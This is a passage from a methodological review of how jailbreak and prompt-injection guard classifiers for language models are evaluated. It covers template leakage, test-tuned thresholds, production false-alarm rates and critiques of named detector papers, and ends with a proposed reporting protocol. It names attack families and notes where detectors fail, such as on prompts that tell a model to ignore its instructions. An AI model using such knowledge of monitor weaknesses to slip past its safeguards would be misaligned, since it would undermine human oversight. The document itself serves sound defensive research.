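Young suggests that the guards may have seen the public prompts in training but acknowledges that the results cannot prove it. The new prompts were also harder. Young wrote many of them to look like ordinary business or research questions, and the ten guards' average error rate was 96.8% on the business prompts and 76.6% on the research prompts.

Difficulty matters a lot, even among public datasets. Error rates were 8.9% to 27.8% on categories from JailbreakBench, but about 55% and 57% on two other public collections of jailbreaks. The guards could have seen any of these prompts in training, so a public prompt is not necessarily easy for them.

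Some guards may also use a different definition of "harmful" from Young's. In one example, a person who claims to work for a vendor asks how to access a company's vendor database. A guard given only this message could reasonably allow it.

The best evidence for memorisation is that the ranking changed. Qwen3Guard caught more of the harmful public prompts than Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B, but fewer of the new ones. If the new prompts were just harder, we would expect the better guard to stay ahead. However, Qwen3Guard has a "controversial" label that suits ambiguous prompts like the new ones, and its score would drop if Young's automatic parser treated that label as safe.

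The age of the guards is unlikely to explain much of the gap. Piet and colleagues trained a detector on one month's jailbreaks, and the share of jailbreaks it missed was only about 5 percentage points higher nine months later. Harder prompts probably account for most of the drop in Young's study, and memorisation may have added to it for some guards. Testing the guards on new prompts that match the style and difficulty of the public ones would separate the two causes better.

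### False alarms in production

Companies that run guard classifiers can measure how often the classifiers flag real traffic. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes Anthropic's system for stopping jailbreaks of its Claude models. On 5,000 random conversations from Claude.ai, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points. That increase is about 19 conversations, so sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 0.2 to 0.6 points.

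Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, report refusal rates on production traffic for four versions of the system, which screens for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons:

| System | Refusal rate on production traffic |
|---|---|
| Previous generation, rebuilt for comparison | 0.073% |
| One classifier that checks each answer together with its prompt | 0.038% |
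| Cheap classifier followed by a more accurate one | 0.036% |
| Final system, a probe followed by a probe and classifier together | 0.050% |

The final figure comes from a month-long trial with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025. Cunningham and colleagues compare it with the 0.38% in the earlier paper, but their rebuilt version of the old system had already removed most of that difference. The two papers also measured different traffic, so the new design alone cannot explain the improvement.

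The first two systems had thresholds set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat prompts, and both refused less than that in production. For MTK, a threshold set on curated prompts produced several times the intended rate of false alarms. Calibrating on real users' prompts does not guarantee the intended rate, but here the error was in the safer direction for users.

These refusal rates include correctly flagged attacks, so the share of harmless traffic that the classifiers refused should be no higher. The rates are far below the 5% budget in the MTK tests, but Anthropic's classifiers have an easier task in one respect, because they detect a narrow class of dangerous requests that few users come close to making.

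A low refusal rate is useful only if the system still catches attacks. Cunningham and colleagues tested classifiers on about 7,000 jailbreak attempts from people whose work they had never used for training, which is a grouped split by attacker. With thresholds set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, only about 1.4% of the attempts got a harmful answer past the best probe. When they combined a probe with a second classifier, they chose the weights on the same test data, which could inflate the combined result. Equal weights worked almost as well, so the effect is probably small.

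Kramár and colleagues at Google also looked for false alarms in real traffic. They tested their probes for Gemini on very long user prompts sampled at random, and kept that kind of data out of both training and validation. A test like this can reveal a threshold that works only on the data used to set it.

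## What published detector papers disclose about folds, thresholds and splits

Tehabsim and colleagues could test MTK's seeds because its developers had released their code. For many detectors, readers have only the paper, so they can judge the reported score only if the researchers describe how they chose folds, seeds and thresholds and how they split the data. Surveys of published research suggest that authors often don't report problems with these choices.

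### Surveys of security papers

Evertz and colleagues deliberately leaked test data in an experiment, and they also surveyed papers from 2023 and 2024 that depend on large language models. They searched eight leading security and software engineering conferences, found more than 1,000 papers, and kept the 72 that met their criteria. About half of these study the security or safety of language models, and the rest use language models for tasks such as finding flaws in code. Two reviewers from a team of 15 independently checked each paper for nine pitfalls and then settled their disagreements, and a larger group decided the hardest cases.

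Their results for data leakage were:

| Label | Meaning | Papers | Papers whose authors discussed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present | Leakage throughout the paper | 15 | 7 |
| Partly present | Leakage in part of the method | 5 | 2 |
| Likely present | Leakage very plausible, but no explicit evidence | 27 | 1 |

The 47 papers make up 65% of the sample, although the survey later gives 57%. Reviewers found explicit evidence of leakage in 20 papers (28%), but most of the 47 cases are only "likely". In a typical likely case, the test data was on the internet before the training cut-off of a language model trained on much of the internet. Nobody outside the company that built the model can check whether the training data included the test data.

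Across all nine pitfalls, authors discussed only 15.7% of the cases that reviewers rated at least "likely present". The figure is low partly because it includes problems that reviewers only suspected. For leakage, authors discussed nine of the 20 confirmed cases but one of the 27 likely ones. Authors may be less open than the rate for confirmed cases suggests, since reviewers can confirm leakage more easily when authors admit it.

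None of the nine pitfalls concerns the choice of fold, seed or threshold. The survey's leakage category also includes test data that was part of a language model's original training data, which is a different problem from jailbreak templates shared between training and test sets. The survey is good evidence that authors seldom discuss weaknesses in their evaluations, but it does not show how common template leakage or thresholds tuned on test data are among guard classifiers.

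An older survey, *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020), does cover thresholds. It reviewed 30 papers on subjects such as malware and network intrusion, published over ten years at the top four security conferences. Every paper had at least three of the ten pitfalls the survey checked for. Data snooping, which means training with information that would not be available in practice, at least partly affected 73% of the papers. The reviewed papers discussed 22% of the problems found in them.

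One of the ten pitfalls is "biased parameter selection", which includes setting a threshold on the test data. It affected at least 17% of the papers but no more than half. The true share could be higher, because reviewers could not judge papers that did not describe their tuning. Arp and colleagues also surveyed the papers' authors, and 62% of the 49 who replied agreed that biased parameter selection is easy to avoid in most cases.

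The fall from 73% to 65% between the two surveys does not show that leakage has become rarer. The surveys define leakage differently and cover different kinds of research, and only the newer one counts likely cases.

### Eight kinds of leakage

Leakage is also common outside computer security. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, collected 22 reviews of errors in 17 scientific fields. Every review had found leakage, and together they identified 294 affected papers. Kapoor and Narayanan call this a lower bound because they could not search every field systematically and most of the reviews had examined the papers' text but not their code. The total is a count rather than a rate, so it cannot be compared with the percentages from the security surveys.

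They sorted the errors into eight types. The examples in the second column apply these types to guard classifiers:

| Type of leakage | Example with a guard classifier |
|---|---|
| No separate test set | Scoring the guard on its own training prompts |
| Preprocessing training and test data together | Copying rare attacks before the split |
| Selecting features on training and test data together | Choosing a probe's layer with the test prompts included |
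| Duplicates | The same jailbreak in two source datasets |
| Features that would not be available in use | Giving a prompt filter the model's answer, which does not exist when the filter has to decide |
| Training on data from after the test period | Testing on March's jailbreaks after training on April's |
| Related examples on both sides | Variants of one template in training and test data |
| A biased test set | Leaving out prompts that are hard to label |

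They don't list setting the threshold on the test data as a separate type of leakage, but it breaks their general rule that test data must stay separate at every step.

Whether the last three types count as leakage depends on what a paper claims. Kapoor and Narayanan accept related examples in both the training and test sets if the claim is about data with the same structure, such as new prompts built from known templates.

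Correcting leakage can also remove one method's apparent advantage over another. Kapoor and Narayanan re-examined studies of civil war prediction in leading political science journals. Every paper that claimed a large advantage for complex models over logistic regression, a much older method, had leakage. After they corrected the leakage, the complex models did not perform substantively better.

### GuardNet's two scores

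*GuardNet* is unusually informative because it discloses choices that would inflate a score. The classifier averages the outputs of three small neural networks and flags a prompt if the average exceeds a threshold. Its developers tested it on 50 prompts they had generated with a language model. F1 was 0.77 at the standard threshold of 0.5 and 0.92 at 0.65, the best threshold in a sweep over the same 50 prompts.

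The abstract reports the threshold calibration and "declared partial information leakage" alongside the 0.92. The leakage arises because the language model that wrote the test prompts may have reproduced publicly known attacks. The developers also warn against tuning a threshold on the final test set.

Some of the 15-point gain from tuning is probably real, because Leeflang and colleagues found inflation of only about six points with 40 patients. A threshold of 0.5 probably suited GuardNet poorly.

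But the developers also used the 50 prompts to compare versions of the detector. They list scores for at least eight versions, and the final one has the highest. The F1 scores and false-positive rates of two earlier versions are consistent with a set of 20 attacks and 30 harmless prompts. If so, the final version made three mistakes (F1 of 0.923) and the next-best version made five (F1 of 0.872), a difference that could easily be luck.

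The developers then tested GuardNet on JBB-Behaviors, a public set of 200 prompts that they had kept out of training, and F1 fell to 0.714. They do not state how many of the prompts are harmful, but their reported recall of 0.85 and false-positive rate of 0.53 give that F1 only if half are. Flagging every prompt would therefore score 0.667, which is 0.047 less than GuardNet and the same as an earlier version, GuardNet-v3.

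The developers call this test blind, but they tried a range of thresholds on these 200 prompts too, and the 0.714 is the result at the best threshold, 0.80. At 0.65, the threshold they had already chosen, GuardNet must flag at least 53% of the harmless prompts, because lowering a threshold can never reduce the number of flags.

AUROC fell by about as much as F1, from 0.947 on the 50 prompts to 0.747 on the 200. Threshold tuning cannot explain that drop. The likely causes are leakage, the choice between versions, and a public test set with different and perhaps harder prompts. With an AUROC of 0.747, GuardNet can still partly distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones.

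The developers also compare GuardNet with ProtectAI's detector, which had an F1 of 1.000 on the 50 prompts and 0.000 on JBB-Behaviors. They take this as evidence that ProtectAI's detector memorised public attacks. However, they present the 0.000 as the best F1 over all thresholds. Flagging every prompt in a balanced set gives an F1 of 0.667, so the sweep must have left out low thresholds. ProtectAI also built its detector to find injected instructions, which a harmful request need not contain.

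### Cross-validation scores that need more explanation

Kadali and Papalexakis (2025), in *Do Internal Layers of LLMs Reveal Patterns for Jailbreak Detection?*, report five-fold cross-validation F1 scores of up to 94.5%. They compressed activations from two language models into a few numbers per prompt and trained simple classifiers on those numbers. They used 240 prompts for one model and 400 for the other.

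They do not state whether each score is the average of the five folds or the best, and they give no spread. "Five-fold F1" normally means an average, so the scores are probably averages. They also compressed the activations of all the prompts together before making the folds, which is a mild form of leakage because the compression does not use the labels.

The 94.5% is the highest of 48 scores for that language model, from six layers, two types of activation and four classifiers. Kadali and Papalexakis describe their work as preliminary and print all 48 scores, which lets readers see how much the results vary. One classifier, a linear support vector machine, scored exactly 77.1% on one type of activation at all six layers. It would get this score if it flagged every prompt and about 63% of the prompts were jailbreaks, but readers cannot check this because the class balance is not given.

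*Detecting Jailbreak Attempts in Clinical Training LLMs Through Automated Linguistic Feature Extraction* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) describes its evaluation much more fully. The detector is designed to flag medical students who push a simulated patient off task. The researchers put each conversation entirely in either the training set (2,021 prompts) or the test set (281 prompts from 11 conversations), and they report the mean and standard deviation over five folds for all seven classifiers they tried.

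One random forest classifier had an F1 of 0.908 in cross-validation and 0.781 on the test set. The change in class balance explains about 9 of the 13 points of this drop. The published precision, recall and accuracy imply that about half the prompts in the folds were jailbreaks, compared with 61 of the 281 test prompts. If its error rates had stayed the same as in cross-validation, the classifier's F1 on the test set would have been about 0.815.

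Leakage may explain some of the rest. The detector has two stages, like the hate-speech detector by Badjatiya and colleagues. Text models rate each prompt on qualities such as professionalism, and a classifier then uses the ratings. Nguyen and colleagues trained both stages on the same conversations but describe cross-validation only for the second. The text models may therefore have trained on the prompts in each test fold, though not on their jailbreak labels. This problem does not affect the 11 test conversations.

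The published AUROCs exaggerate the drop from cross-validation to the test set. The random forest's reported AUROC is 0.966 in cross-validation and 0.871 on the test set, but the test figure is exactly the average of its detection rate and the share of harmless prompts it let through at a single threshold. That average is a different metric from AUROC, and in cross-validation it would have been about 0.91.

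### Where researchers set the threshold

Several recent papers set thresholds without using the test data. *SALLIE* (2026), which presents a detector for text and images, chooses the threshold that misses the fewest attacks on validation data while keeping the false-positive rate below 0.1%, then keeps it fixed. It notes that the false-positive rate may differ on new data, and it gives confidence bounds for results with no observed errors. *AlignTree* (Goren, Katz and Wolf, 2026) chooses its threshold on validation data using a version of F1 that gives more weight to precision. *SelfGuard* (Jing, Guo and colleagues, 2026) also uses validation data, and its main results are AUROCs.

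*Confidently Wrong* (2026) sets the threshold for each of three released detectors to flag 1% of ordinary harmless prompts, then uses it unchanged on new kinds of attack. *MechAudit-40* (2026) sets out a protocol that forbids choosing the final threshold from the test results. The protocol also allows reporting a detection rate at 0.1% false positives only if there are enough harmless test prompts to measure a false-positive rate that low.

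A separate calibration set can still be too small. *Learning to Detect Unseen Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) uses about 100 pairs of images and questions to set thresholds for its own detector and all its competitors, which is fair to every method. But a 1% false-positive rate on 100 items allows only one false alarm, and the true false-positive rate of a threshold chosen that way averages about 2%. *Learning to Detect Unknown Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) uses about 200 pairs.

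Some papers combine good and bad practice. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* reports F1 at a threshold chosen on validation data, but takes its detection rates at low false-positive rates directly from the ROC curve. An operator could expect to match the F1 on similar data, but would have to find the low-false-positive threshold again on other data and might miss the target false-positive rate.

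Researchers can also tune a decision rule that has no numerical threshold. *GLiGuard* (2026) uses benchmarks to compare ways of combining a guard's verdicts, and adopts the rule with the highest average F1, 87.7 against 87.0 for the simplest rule. If the choice was based on those results alone, it raised the reported average by at most 0.7 points over the simplest rule.

Leaving a released detector at its default threshold avoids inflating its results but can make comparisons unfair. Shire and Kim tuned only their own detectors and left other teams' at their defaults, so they advise against comparing F1 between the two groups and treat AUROC as the better guide. A detection rate measured at a default threshold can also come with a high false-positive rate. *PromptShield* (2025) reports that Meta's PromptGuard caught 22.8% of attacks and flagged about 3% of harmless inputs at its default threshold,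 but caught only 12.8% of attacks when the researchers limited false positives to 1%.

### How researchers split the data

A paper can disclose template leakage without calling it leakage. Goren and colleagues state that attacks made by two automatic methods, PAIR and AutoDAN, appear in both their training and test data, and that no individual prompt appears in both. Readers can therefore compare familiar and unfamiliar attacks. With the smallest language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, the share of attacks that succeeded changed as follows:

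| Attack source | In the training data? | Without AlignTree | With AlignTree |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | Yes | 51% | 6% |
| AutoDAN | Yes | 48% | 0% |
| MalwareGen | No | 91% | 4% |
| PromptInject | No | 50% | 41% |

AlignTree stopped nearly all the attacks from familiar methods and failed only on PromptInject, which tells a model to ignore its instructions. But it also stopped nearly all the malware requests in MalwareGen, so familiarity with the attack method cannot fully explain its results. MalwareGen may resemble the many plainly harmful requests in the training data.

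Qiu and Li divided each of their four datasets into four parts, for adapting the text model, training the classifier, choosing settings, and testing. The test parts have 896 to 12,006 examples. In TomGibbs, the dataset of cipher attacks, they kept all examples with the same goal in the same part. For WildGuardMix and BeaverTails, they pooled the official training and test sets and drew a new random split. BeaverTails pairs the same question with different answers, so a random split can put one question in both training and test data. However, the label depends on the answer, so a classifier cannot simply memorise a label for each question.

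A random split can put the same request both inside and outside the test set. In *MoJE*, Cornacchia, Zizzo and colleagues (2024) trained a separate classifier on each of four attack collections and reported an overall AUROC of 0.995. One collection consists of the 512 requests in another with machine-optimised suffixes added. They describe a random 80/20 split, so for about 80% of the suffix attacks in the test set, the same request without the suffix would have been outside the test set.

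They also write that the test set helped in "identifying the best model", which sounds like they selected the model on test data. If so, the selection had little effect on the reported score. Of the 20 feature combinations they list, the best scores 0.956 on their version of F1, and the one in their main results scores 0.953.

More seriously, when Cornacchia and colleagues tested MoJE on three attack datasets from outside its training data, it caught 7% of the attacks in one and none in the other two. After they trained extra classifiers on those datasets, it caught 94%, 60% and 47%. They present this improvement as an advantage of MoJE's design, which makes new classifiers easy to add, but the results also show that the AUROC of 0.995 applied only to sources in MoJE's training data.

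### Seeds and sample sizes

The better-documented papers commonly average results over seeds. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) trains a detector on WildGuardMix and reports the mean of three seeds on that dataset's test data and seven other benchmarks. Based on resampling the test prompts, the paper states that improvements of at least 0.5 F1 points are statistically significant. That is doubtful for the smallest benchmark, SimpleSafetyTests, which has only 100 prompts, all harmful. If the detector misses one more prompt with each of the three seeds, the average F1 for harmful prompts falls by about 0.5 points.

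Large test sets can also contain few harmful examples. The test set in *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* has 6,998 examples, of which about 249 are harmful. The paper's best classifier has an average precision of 0.885 (95% interval 0.84 to 0.93), measured across all thresholds. The interval is wide because recall depends only on those few harmful examples.

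The table compares eight papers from 2025 and 2026. They are a purposive sample, chosen to show a range of practices, so the number of papers in which a practice appears is not an estimate of how common it is:

| Paper | Folds or seeds | Threshold | Split and test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Akhi | Mean of three seeds | Fixed at 0.5 | New texts and withheld attack types; 1,229 prompts |
| Fomin | All folds pooled | Fixed at 0.5 | Random folds, then whole datasets held out; about 105,000 prompts |
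| *GuardNet* | Best of at least eight versions | Swept on the test prompts | 50 prompts with declared leakage; 200 public prompts |
| Kadali and Papalexakis | Five folds; mean or best not stated | Not stated | Features computed before the folds; 240 and 400 prompts |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Mean and standard deviation of five folds | Software default | Grouped by conversation; 281 prompts |
| *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* | Mean of three splits | Validation data for F1; ROC curve for low false-positive rates | Familiar data, then unfamiliar kinds |
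| *SALLIE* | Mean of three seeds for one method, single runs for others | Validation data | Held-out test datasets |
| Shire and Kim | Mean of five seeds | Validation data, separately for each seed | Grouped by source prompt; 3,918 prompts |

### The missing best-fold papers

Searches of preprints from 2025 and 2026 found no detector paper that discloses reporting only its best fold or seed. Kadali and Papalexakis come closest, but only because they do not specify what their scores represent.

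This is weak evidence that the practice is rare, because a search can find only what authors write down. Researchers who see the problem with reporting the best fold will usually report the average, and those who don't see it have no reason to mention that they chose the best fold. A single unexplained F1 score could come from one run, an average or the best of fifty runs. Goehausen and Sousa avoid this ambiguity by reporting the spread across folds.

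Authors sometimes disclose other ways they selected the best result. The Qwen3Guard averages use the better of two modes on each benchmark, and GuardNet's scores use the best threshold on each test set. Readers can see these choices because they affect how they would run the detector, but cannot see from a paper whether the authors picked the best fold or seed.

A survey that relies on papers alone would miss details that appear only in the code. The code for MTK, for example, contained a different seed for each language model, and Arango and colleagues found the errors in both hate-speech detectors by examining code.

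## Reporting standards that would make a score trustworthy

Researchers can avoid most of this inflation by doing the usual evaluation steps in the right order. They also need to report enough detail for readers to see that they did.

### A protocol in six steps

Suppose a team is fine-tuning a small text model to detect jailbreaks. The team has 10,000 attacks built from 200 templates and 10,000 harmless prompts, all from ten datasets. It also has 4,000 harmless prompts from real users. The figures in this example are invented.

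1. Group the prompts. The team records the source and template of every prompt, and links prompts that share a template or are near-copies. The attacks form 200 groups of about 50.
2. Split the data by group. The team puts 120 templates (6,000 attacks) in the training set and 40 templates (2,000 attacks) in each of the validation and test sets, and divides the harmless prompts in the same proportions. It paraphrases or copies rare attacks only after the split, and only within the training set. This removes template leakage.
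3. Make every choice without the test set. The team compares four training settings, with five seeds each, and keeps the setting with the best average validation score. This removes the inflation from picking the best of 20 detectors by test score.
4. Freeze the threshold. For each seed, the team sets the threshold on 2,000 of the real users' prompts. A 1% false-positive rate would allow 20 false alarms, but the team allows only 12, to be 95% confident that the true rate is below 1%. This removes the inflation from a test-tuned threshold.
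5. Score once. The team runs the five detectors on the test attacks and the other 2,000 real users' prompts. If it then changes a detector because of the results, the test set has become a validation set, and the team needs new test data. This stops selection bias from returning through repeated testing.
6. Report the mean and spread. The five seeds catch 66%, 69%, 71%, 73% and 76% of the attacks, so the mean is 71% and the standard deviation is 3.8 points. Reporting only the best seed would add 5 points.

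The split in step 2 does not separate source datasets. If it did, only two of the ten would be in the test set, and the result would depend heavily on which two. The team instead measures the effect of new sources with LODO, which holds out each dataset in turn.

The test set has 2,000 attacks built from only 40 templates, which makes the 71% detection rate much less certain than it looks. If the attacks were unrelated, the 95% interval would be about 69% to 73%. If errors on variants of the same template have a correlation of 0.5, the test set is only as informative as about 78 unrelated attacks, and the interval is 61% to 81%. The team can calculate an interval that accounts for this correlation by repeatedly resampling whole templates instead of individual prompts.

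### What the paper should print

The paper on this detector would then report:

| Result | Hypothetical detector |
|---|---|
| TPR at an intended FPR of 1% | 71% (95% interval 61% to 81%) |
| FPR on new prompts from real users | 0.7% (0.4% to 1.2%) |
| TPR for each attack family | Role play 92%, persuasion 84%, translation 70%, encoding 38% |
| TPR with a random split, a grouped split and LODO | 94%, 71% and 58% |
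| F1, and F1 for flagging everything | 0.83 and 0.67 |

Readers who saw only the random-split score would expect the detector to miss 6% of attacks, but it misses 29% when the templates are new. If the paper claims that the detector catches new jailbreak templates, the 23-point difference is inflation. The further 13-point loss under LODO reflects both leakage and real distribution shift, and readers cannot separate the two from the three scores alone.

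Tehabsim and colleagues similarly recommend reporting the source of the calibration data, the false-positive rate on realistic traffic, and the detection rate for each attack family at a stated false-positive rate. For detectors that use reference prompts, they also ask for results from several random draws of those prompts.

#### More than one false-positive rate

How two detectors compare can depend on the false-positive rate. Fomin set the threshold of the Llama-3.1-8B probe to match the false-positive rate of each of two released guards. At 3.0%, the probe caught 55.6% of jailbreaks and LlamaGuard caught 28.9%. At 0.4%, the probe caught only 20.4%, while Prompt Guard 2 caught 48.5%. An operator who can tolerate very few false alarms would overrate the probe if a paper reported only the first comparison.

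#### Harmless prompts that match each attack family

Akhi's classifier learned to flag encoded text whether or not it was harmful, and ProtectAI's second detector has the same weakness. The ProtectAI detector flagged 98% of malicious prompts in unfamiliar encodings, but also 88% of harmless ones. A paper should therefore report each family's detection rate next to the false-positive rate on harmless prompts in the same format.

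#### Baselines that need no skill

Comparing a classifier's F1 with the F1 for flagging every prompt can show when a high score comes from over-flagging. On Akhi's second test set, deepset's classifier had an F1 of 83.0%, compared with 81.6% for ProtectAI's first detector. But deepset's classifier flagged 332 of the 418 harmless prompts, and flagging every prompt in the set would have given an F1 of 79.5%.

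AUROC needs a different baseline, because flagging everything always gives 0.5. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) describes a good one for AgentDojo, a test environment for AI agents. The baseline is a simple classifier that uses seven numbers: four for the position in the conversation and three for the lengths of the prompt and the tool outputs. Without using the language model's activations, it reached an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, close to the probes' 0.97 to 1.00.

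A grouped split would not have exposed this shortcut. The baseline still had an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.96 in applications absent from the training data, because the injections came at predictable moments and made the tool outputs longer. When the injected conversations were compared with copies that lacked the injected text, the baseline's AUROC fell to between 0.65 and 0.75. The probes had a median AUROC of about 0.9 on that comparison, so they had learned something about the injections themselves. Reporting the baseline's score would show readers how much of a probe's score to discount.

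### Gate AI, a vendor's attempt at a standard

Some published evaluations tune a separate threshold for each dataset, and some do not state the false-positive rate at which they measured detection. Goehausen and Sousa set out to fix both problems. They tested their own company's detector, Gate AI, on 12,111 prompts from 16 public benchmarks. Their preprint follows much of the protocol above and is more open than most detector papers.

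The main strength of Goehausen and Sousa's paper is that its overall results use a single threshold for all 16 benchmarks. They report precision, recall and the false-positive rate at two thresholds. The stricter threshold gives an F1 of 97.4% with 1.0% false positives, and the looser one gives 98.7% with 4.2%. A reader who saw only F1 would prefer the looser threshold, although it flags about four times as many harmless prompts. They also run a second cross-validation that keeps near-copies in the same fold, and they acknowledge that their matched comparisons with competitors choose thresholds using the same prompts they score.

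Goehausen and Sousa compute the overall score from ordinary folds, which can put near-copies of a prompt in both the training and test data. They use the grouped folds only as a diagnostic and do not report the difference between the two F1 scores, which readers need to judge the leakage. The grouping relies on text similarity, so it can miss prompts that share a short template.

#### Where the threshold came from

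The preprint gives two sources for the stricter threshold, the out-of-fold predictions and the inner validation data. The second source may belong to the looser threshold, 0.5, which matches the median of the five thresholds chosen on inner validation data.

The contradiction hardly affects F1 but matters for the false-positive rate. If Goehausen and Sousa searched the out-of-fold predictions for the highest F1 with at most 1% false positives, the 1.0% was a condition of the search, not an independent measurement. Their F1 for flagging every prompt implies that about 3,260 prompts are harmless, so a 1% rate means about 33 false alarms. With so few, the true rate on new prompts from the same benchmarks could plausibly be between 0.7% and 1.4%.

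#### Checks that cannot detect leakage

Even identical thresholds across all five folds would not be evidence against leakage, although Goehausen and Sousa call the supposedly tight clustering of the thresholds "the leak-free signal". Random assignment would spread the variants of a template over all five folds, which would raise every fold's score and make the results look more stable.

Their random-label check has a more basic flaw. They shuffle the true labels and compare them with predictions the detector has already made. The shuffled labels are unrelated to those predictions, so the score will be at chance even if every test prompt was in the training set.

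The reported result also does not match the described method. If a share p of the prompts are attacks and the detector flags a share q, the expected F1 after shuffling is 2pq / (p + q). Gate AI flags 70% to 73% of the prompts, depending on the threshold, so the F1 should be 71% to 74%. The reported F1 is 84.44%, exactly the score from flagging every prompt. One possible explanation is that the check searched for the best threshold after shuffling, since flagging everything gives the highest expected F1 when scores carry no information.

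A useful version of this check would give each template a random label, apply that label to all the template's variants, and retrain the detector. The detector could then do better than chance on a random split only by recognising templates, so its score would show how well a detector can do by memorisation alone. Goehausen and Sousa mention retraining on shuffled labels, but it is not part of their regular checks. Their version also shuffles the labels prompt by prompt, so variants of a template would get different labels and memorising the template would not help.

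Two of their other checks, designed to find different problems, would look better if there were leakage:

| Check | Effect of leaked templates |
|---|---|
| Similar thresholds and scores across folds | Little change, or more similar results |
| Existing predictions scored against shuffled labels | None |
| A classifier that tries to tell training prompts from test prompts | Harder to tell apart, so the check looks better |
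| Gap between training and test scores | Smaller gap, so the check looks better |
| Ordinary folds compared with grouped folds | Larger gap, if the grouping finds the shared templates |
| LODO | Lower score than in ordinary cross-validation, though distribution shift has the same effect |

A long list of passed checks is therefore weak evidence unless at least some of them would fail when leakage is present.

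#### Selective comparisons with competitors

The abstract states that every comparison with another detector uses a matched false-positive rate, but the notes to the results table describe a narrower rule. Lakera Guard has its own column, while for other competitors the table shows a matched result only if changing the threshold improves Gate AI's score.

The choice of threshold can reverse a comparison. On the 125 prompts from BIPIA, Gate AI's F1 is 80.2% at the common threshold, 7.8 points below the best competitor, but 91.9% at a threshold chosen for that dataset, 3.9 points above that competitor. Goehausen and Sousa report both figures, which is better than reporting only the second, but a fair table would also include the matched results that went against Gate AI.

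The company's customers may also see different results, because the deployed model was trained on additional data. The preprint acknowledges this but gives no false-positive rate for production traffic.

### Existing checklists and guidelines

Kapoor and Narayanan developed model info sheets to help researchers find leakage before they publish. An info sheet has 21 questions, which ask researchers to make three arguments:

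- The test data stayed separate from the training data during preprocessing, modelling and evaluation.
- Every feature the model uses is legitimate for the task.
- The test data come from the population that the paper makes claims about.

For a guard classifier, researchers would have to explain in the first argument how they chose the seed and threshold. In the third, they would have to state whether they claim to detect known templates or new ones. A reviewer could then challenge a specific claim instead of guessing what the researchers did.

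Kapoor and Narayanan applied the sheets to the four civil war papers in which they had found leakage, and concluded that the sheets would have detected every error. This is weak evidence of how well the sheets work in practice, because Kapoor and Narayanan already knew about the errors. The researchers who made the errors might have filled in the same sheets confidently and incorrectly. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that incorrect answers could give reviewers false assurance, and that nobody can verify the answers without the code and data.

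REFORMS is a checklist of 32 items that 19 researchers from several fields agreed on, according to AI Snake Oil's *Introducing the REFORMS checklist for ML-based science*. It covers leakage and also errors of interpretation, such as claiming that a medical model is ready for use when nobody has tested it outside the original conditions. A paper makes the same kind of error if it reports an accurate score for familiar jailbreaks and then claims that its classifier detects jailbreaks in general. The article acknowledges that a checklist is "far from enough".

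Evertz and colleagues wrote their guidelines specifically for security research that uses language models, and they keep an updated version online. They ask researchers to do three things:

- Describe the exact model and evaluation procedure.
- Explain where the data came from, and check whether the test data was public before the model's training cut-off.
- Check that the model suits the task, for example that it can read the whole input and does not rely on irrelevant cues.

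Good evidence supports asking papers to report the exact model version. Evertz and colleagues re-ran a hate-speech detector with three versions of GPT-4, and recall on the same tweets was 82.1%, 61.5% and 41.0%. A guard built on a commercial model could change just as much under the same name, so a paper's score is valid only for the version tested.

However, like the nine pitfalls in the survey, the guidelines don't cover the choice of fold, seed or threshold. They are also hard to apply consistently. The survey's reviewers had detailed instructions and had practised on a few papers, but their agreement averaged 0.55 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Authors working alone would probably agree less.

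#### Do checklists change practice?

Kapoor and Narayanan say that checklists have improved reporting in the few fields that adopted them, but they do not test whether info sheets reduce leakage in new papers. Princeton University's website for the project, *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, describes the sheets as voluntary. By May 2024, its list of affected papers had grown from 294 to 648. The list grows whenever someone adds another review of past errors, so the increase does not show that leakage was becoming more common or that the sheets had failed.

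Evidence from medicine suggests that publishing a standard does not ensure that researchers follow it. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a checklist for studies that use language models to summarise medical texts, cites a review of 216 papers, 211 of which did not refer to any reporting standard. The review rated 192 papers as at high risk of bias. Some of the 211 may have followed good practice without citing a standard, but the ratings suggest that most did not.

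A checklist can also leave out the details that matter most for inflation. *Checklist for Reproducibility of Deep Learning in Medical Imaging* omits two items that its 11 experts considered but judged neither essential nor relevant. The first covered which images were in each split, or which seed produced the split, and the second covered how researchers decided when to stop training. A paper on a safety classifier could satisfy all 26 remaining items and still not let readers reconstruct its split.

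Journals and conferences could make a checklist compulsory, which would help with questions that have simple answers, such as the number of seeds. A secret test set held by an independent organisation is a stronger safeguard, because researchers cannot tune a threshold on prompts they have never seen. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) keeps its attacks secret, partly to reduce overfitting to the benchmark. But the attacks use known techniques, so a secret set can still resemble a detector's training data, and outsiders cannot check for overlap. The organisation also has to limit submissions, or developers could submit many versions and report the best. Kapoor and Narayanan recommend secret test sets where possible, but warn that these sets can lead a field to concentrate on one metric.

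### Objections to stricter reporting

#### It costs too much compute

Several parts of the protocol require almost no extra compute. A grouped split needs no more training than a random one, and freezing a threshold needs none. The hypothetical team trains 20 models to choose a setting. Repeating the evaluation with a random split adds five more, and running LODO with one seed adds ten, for a total of 35. Choosing the setting again for every held-out dataset would be more rigorous, but it would take 200 training runs for LODO alone.

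Fomin notes that each LODO run takes minutes for a linear probe, but that LODO could take too much compute for a guard that needs compute-intensive fine-tuning. Even with probes, Fomin did not run matching cross-validation on the 70-billion-parameter Llama because of the compute required.

Holding out whole categories of datasets takes one run per category, which is fewer runs than holding out each dataset separately (LODO). Fomin also tested this approach, holding out categories such as all the plain harmful requests. Overall accuracy was 2.6 points lower than with LODO, so the test is also slightly stricter.

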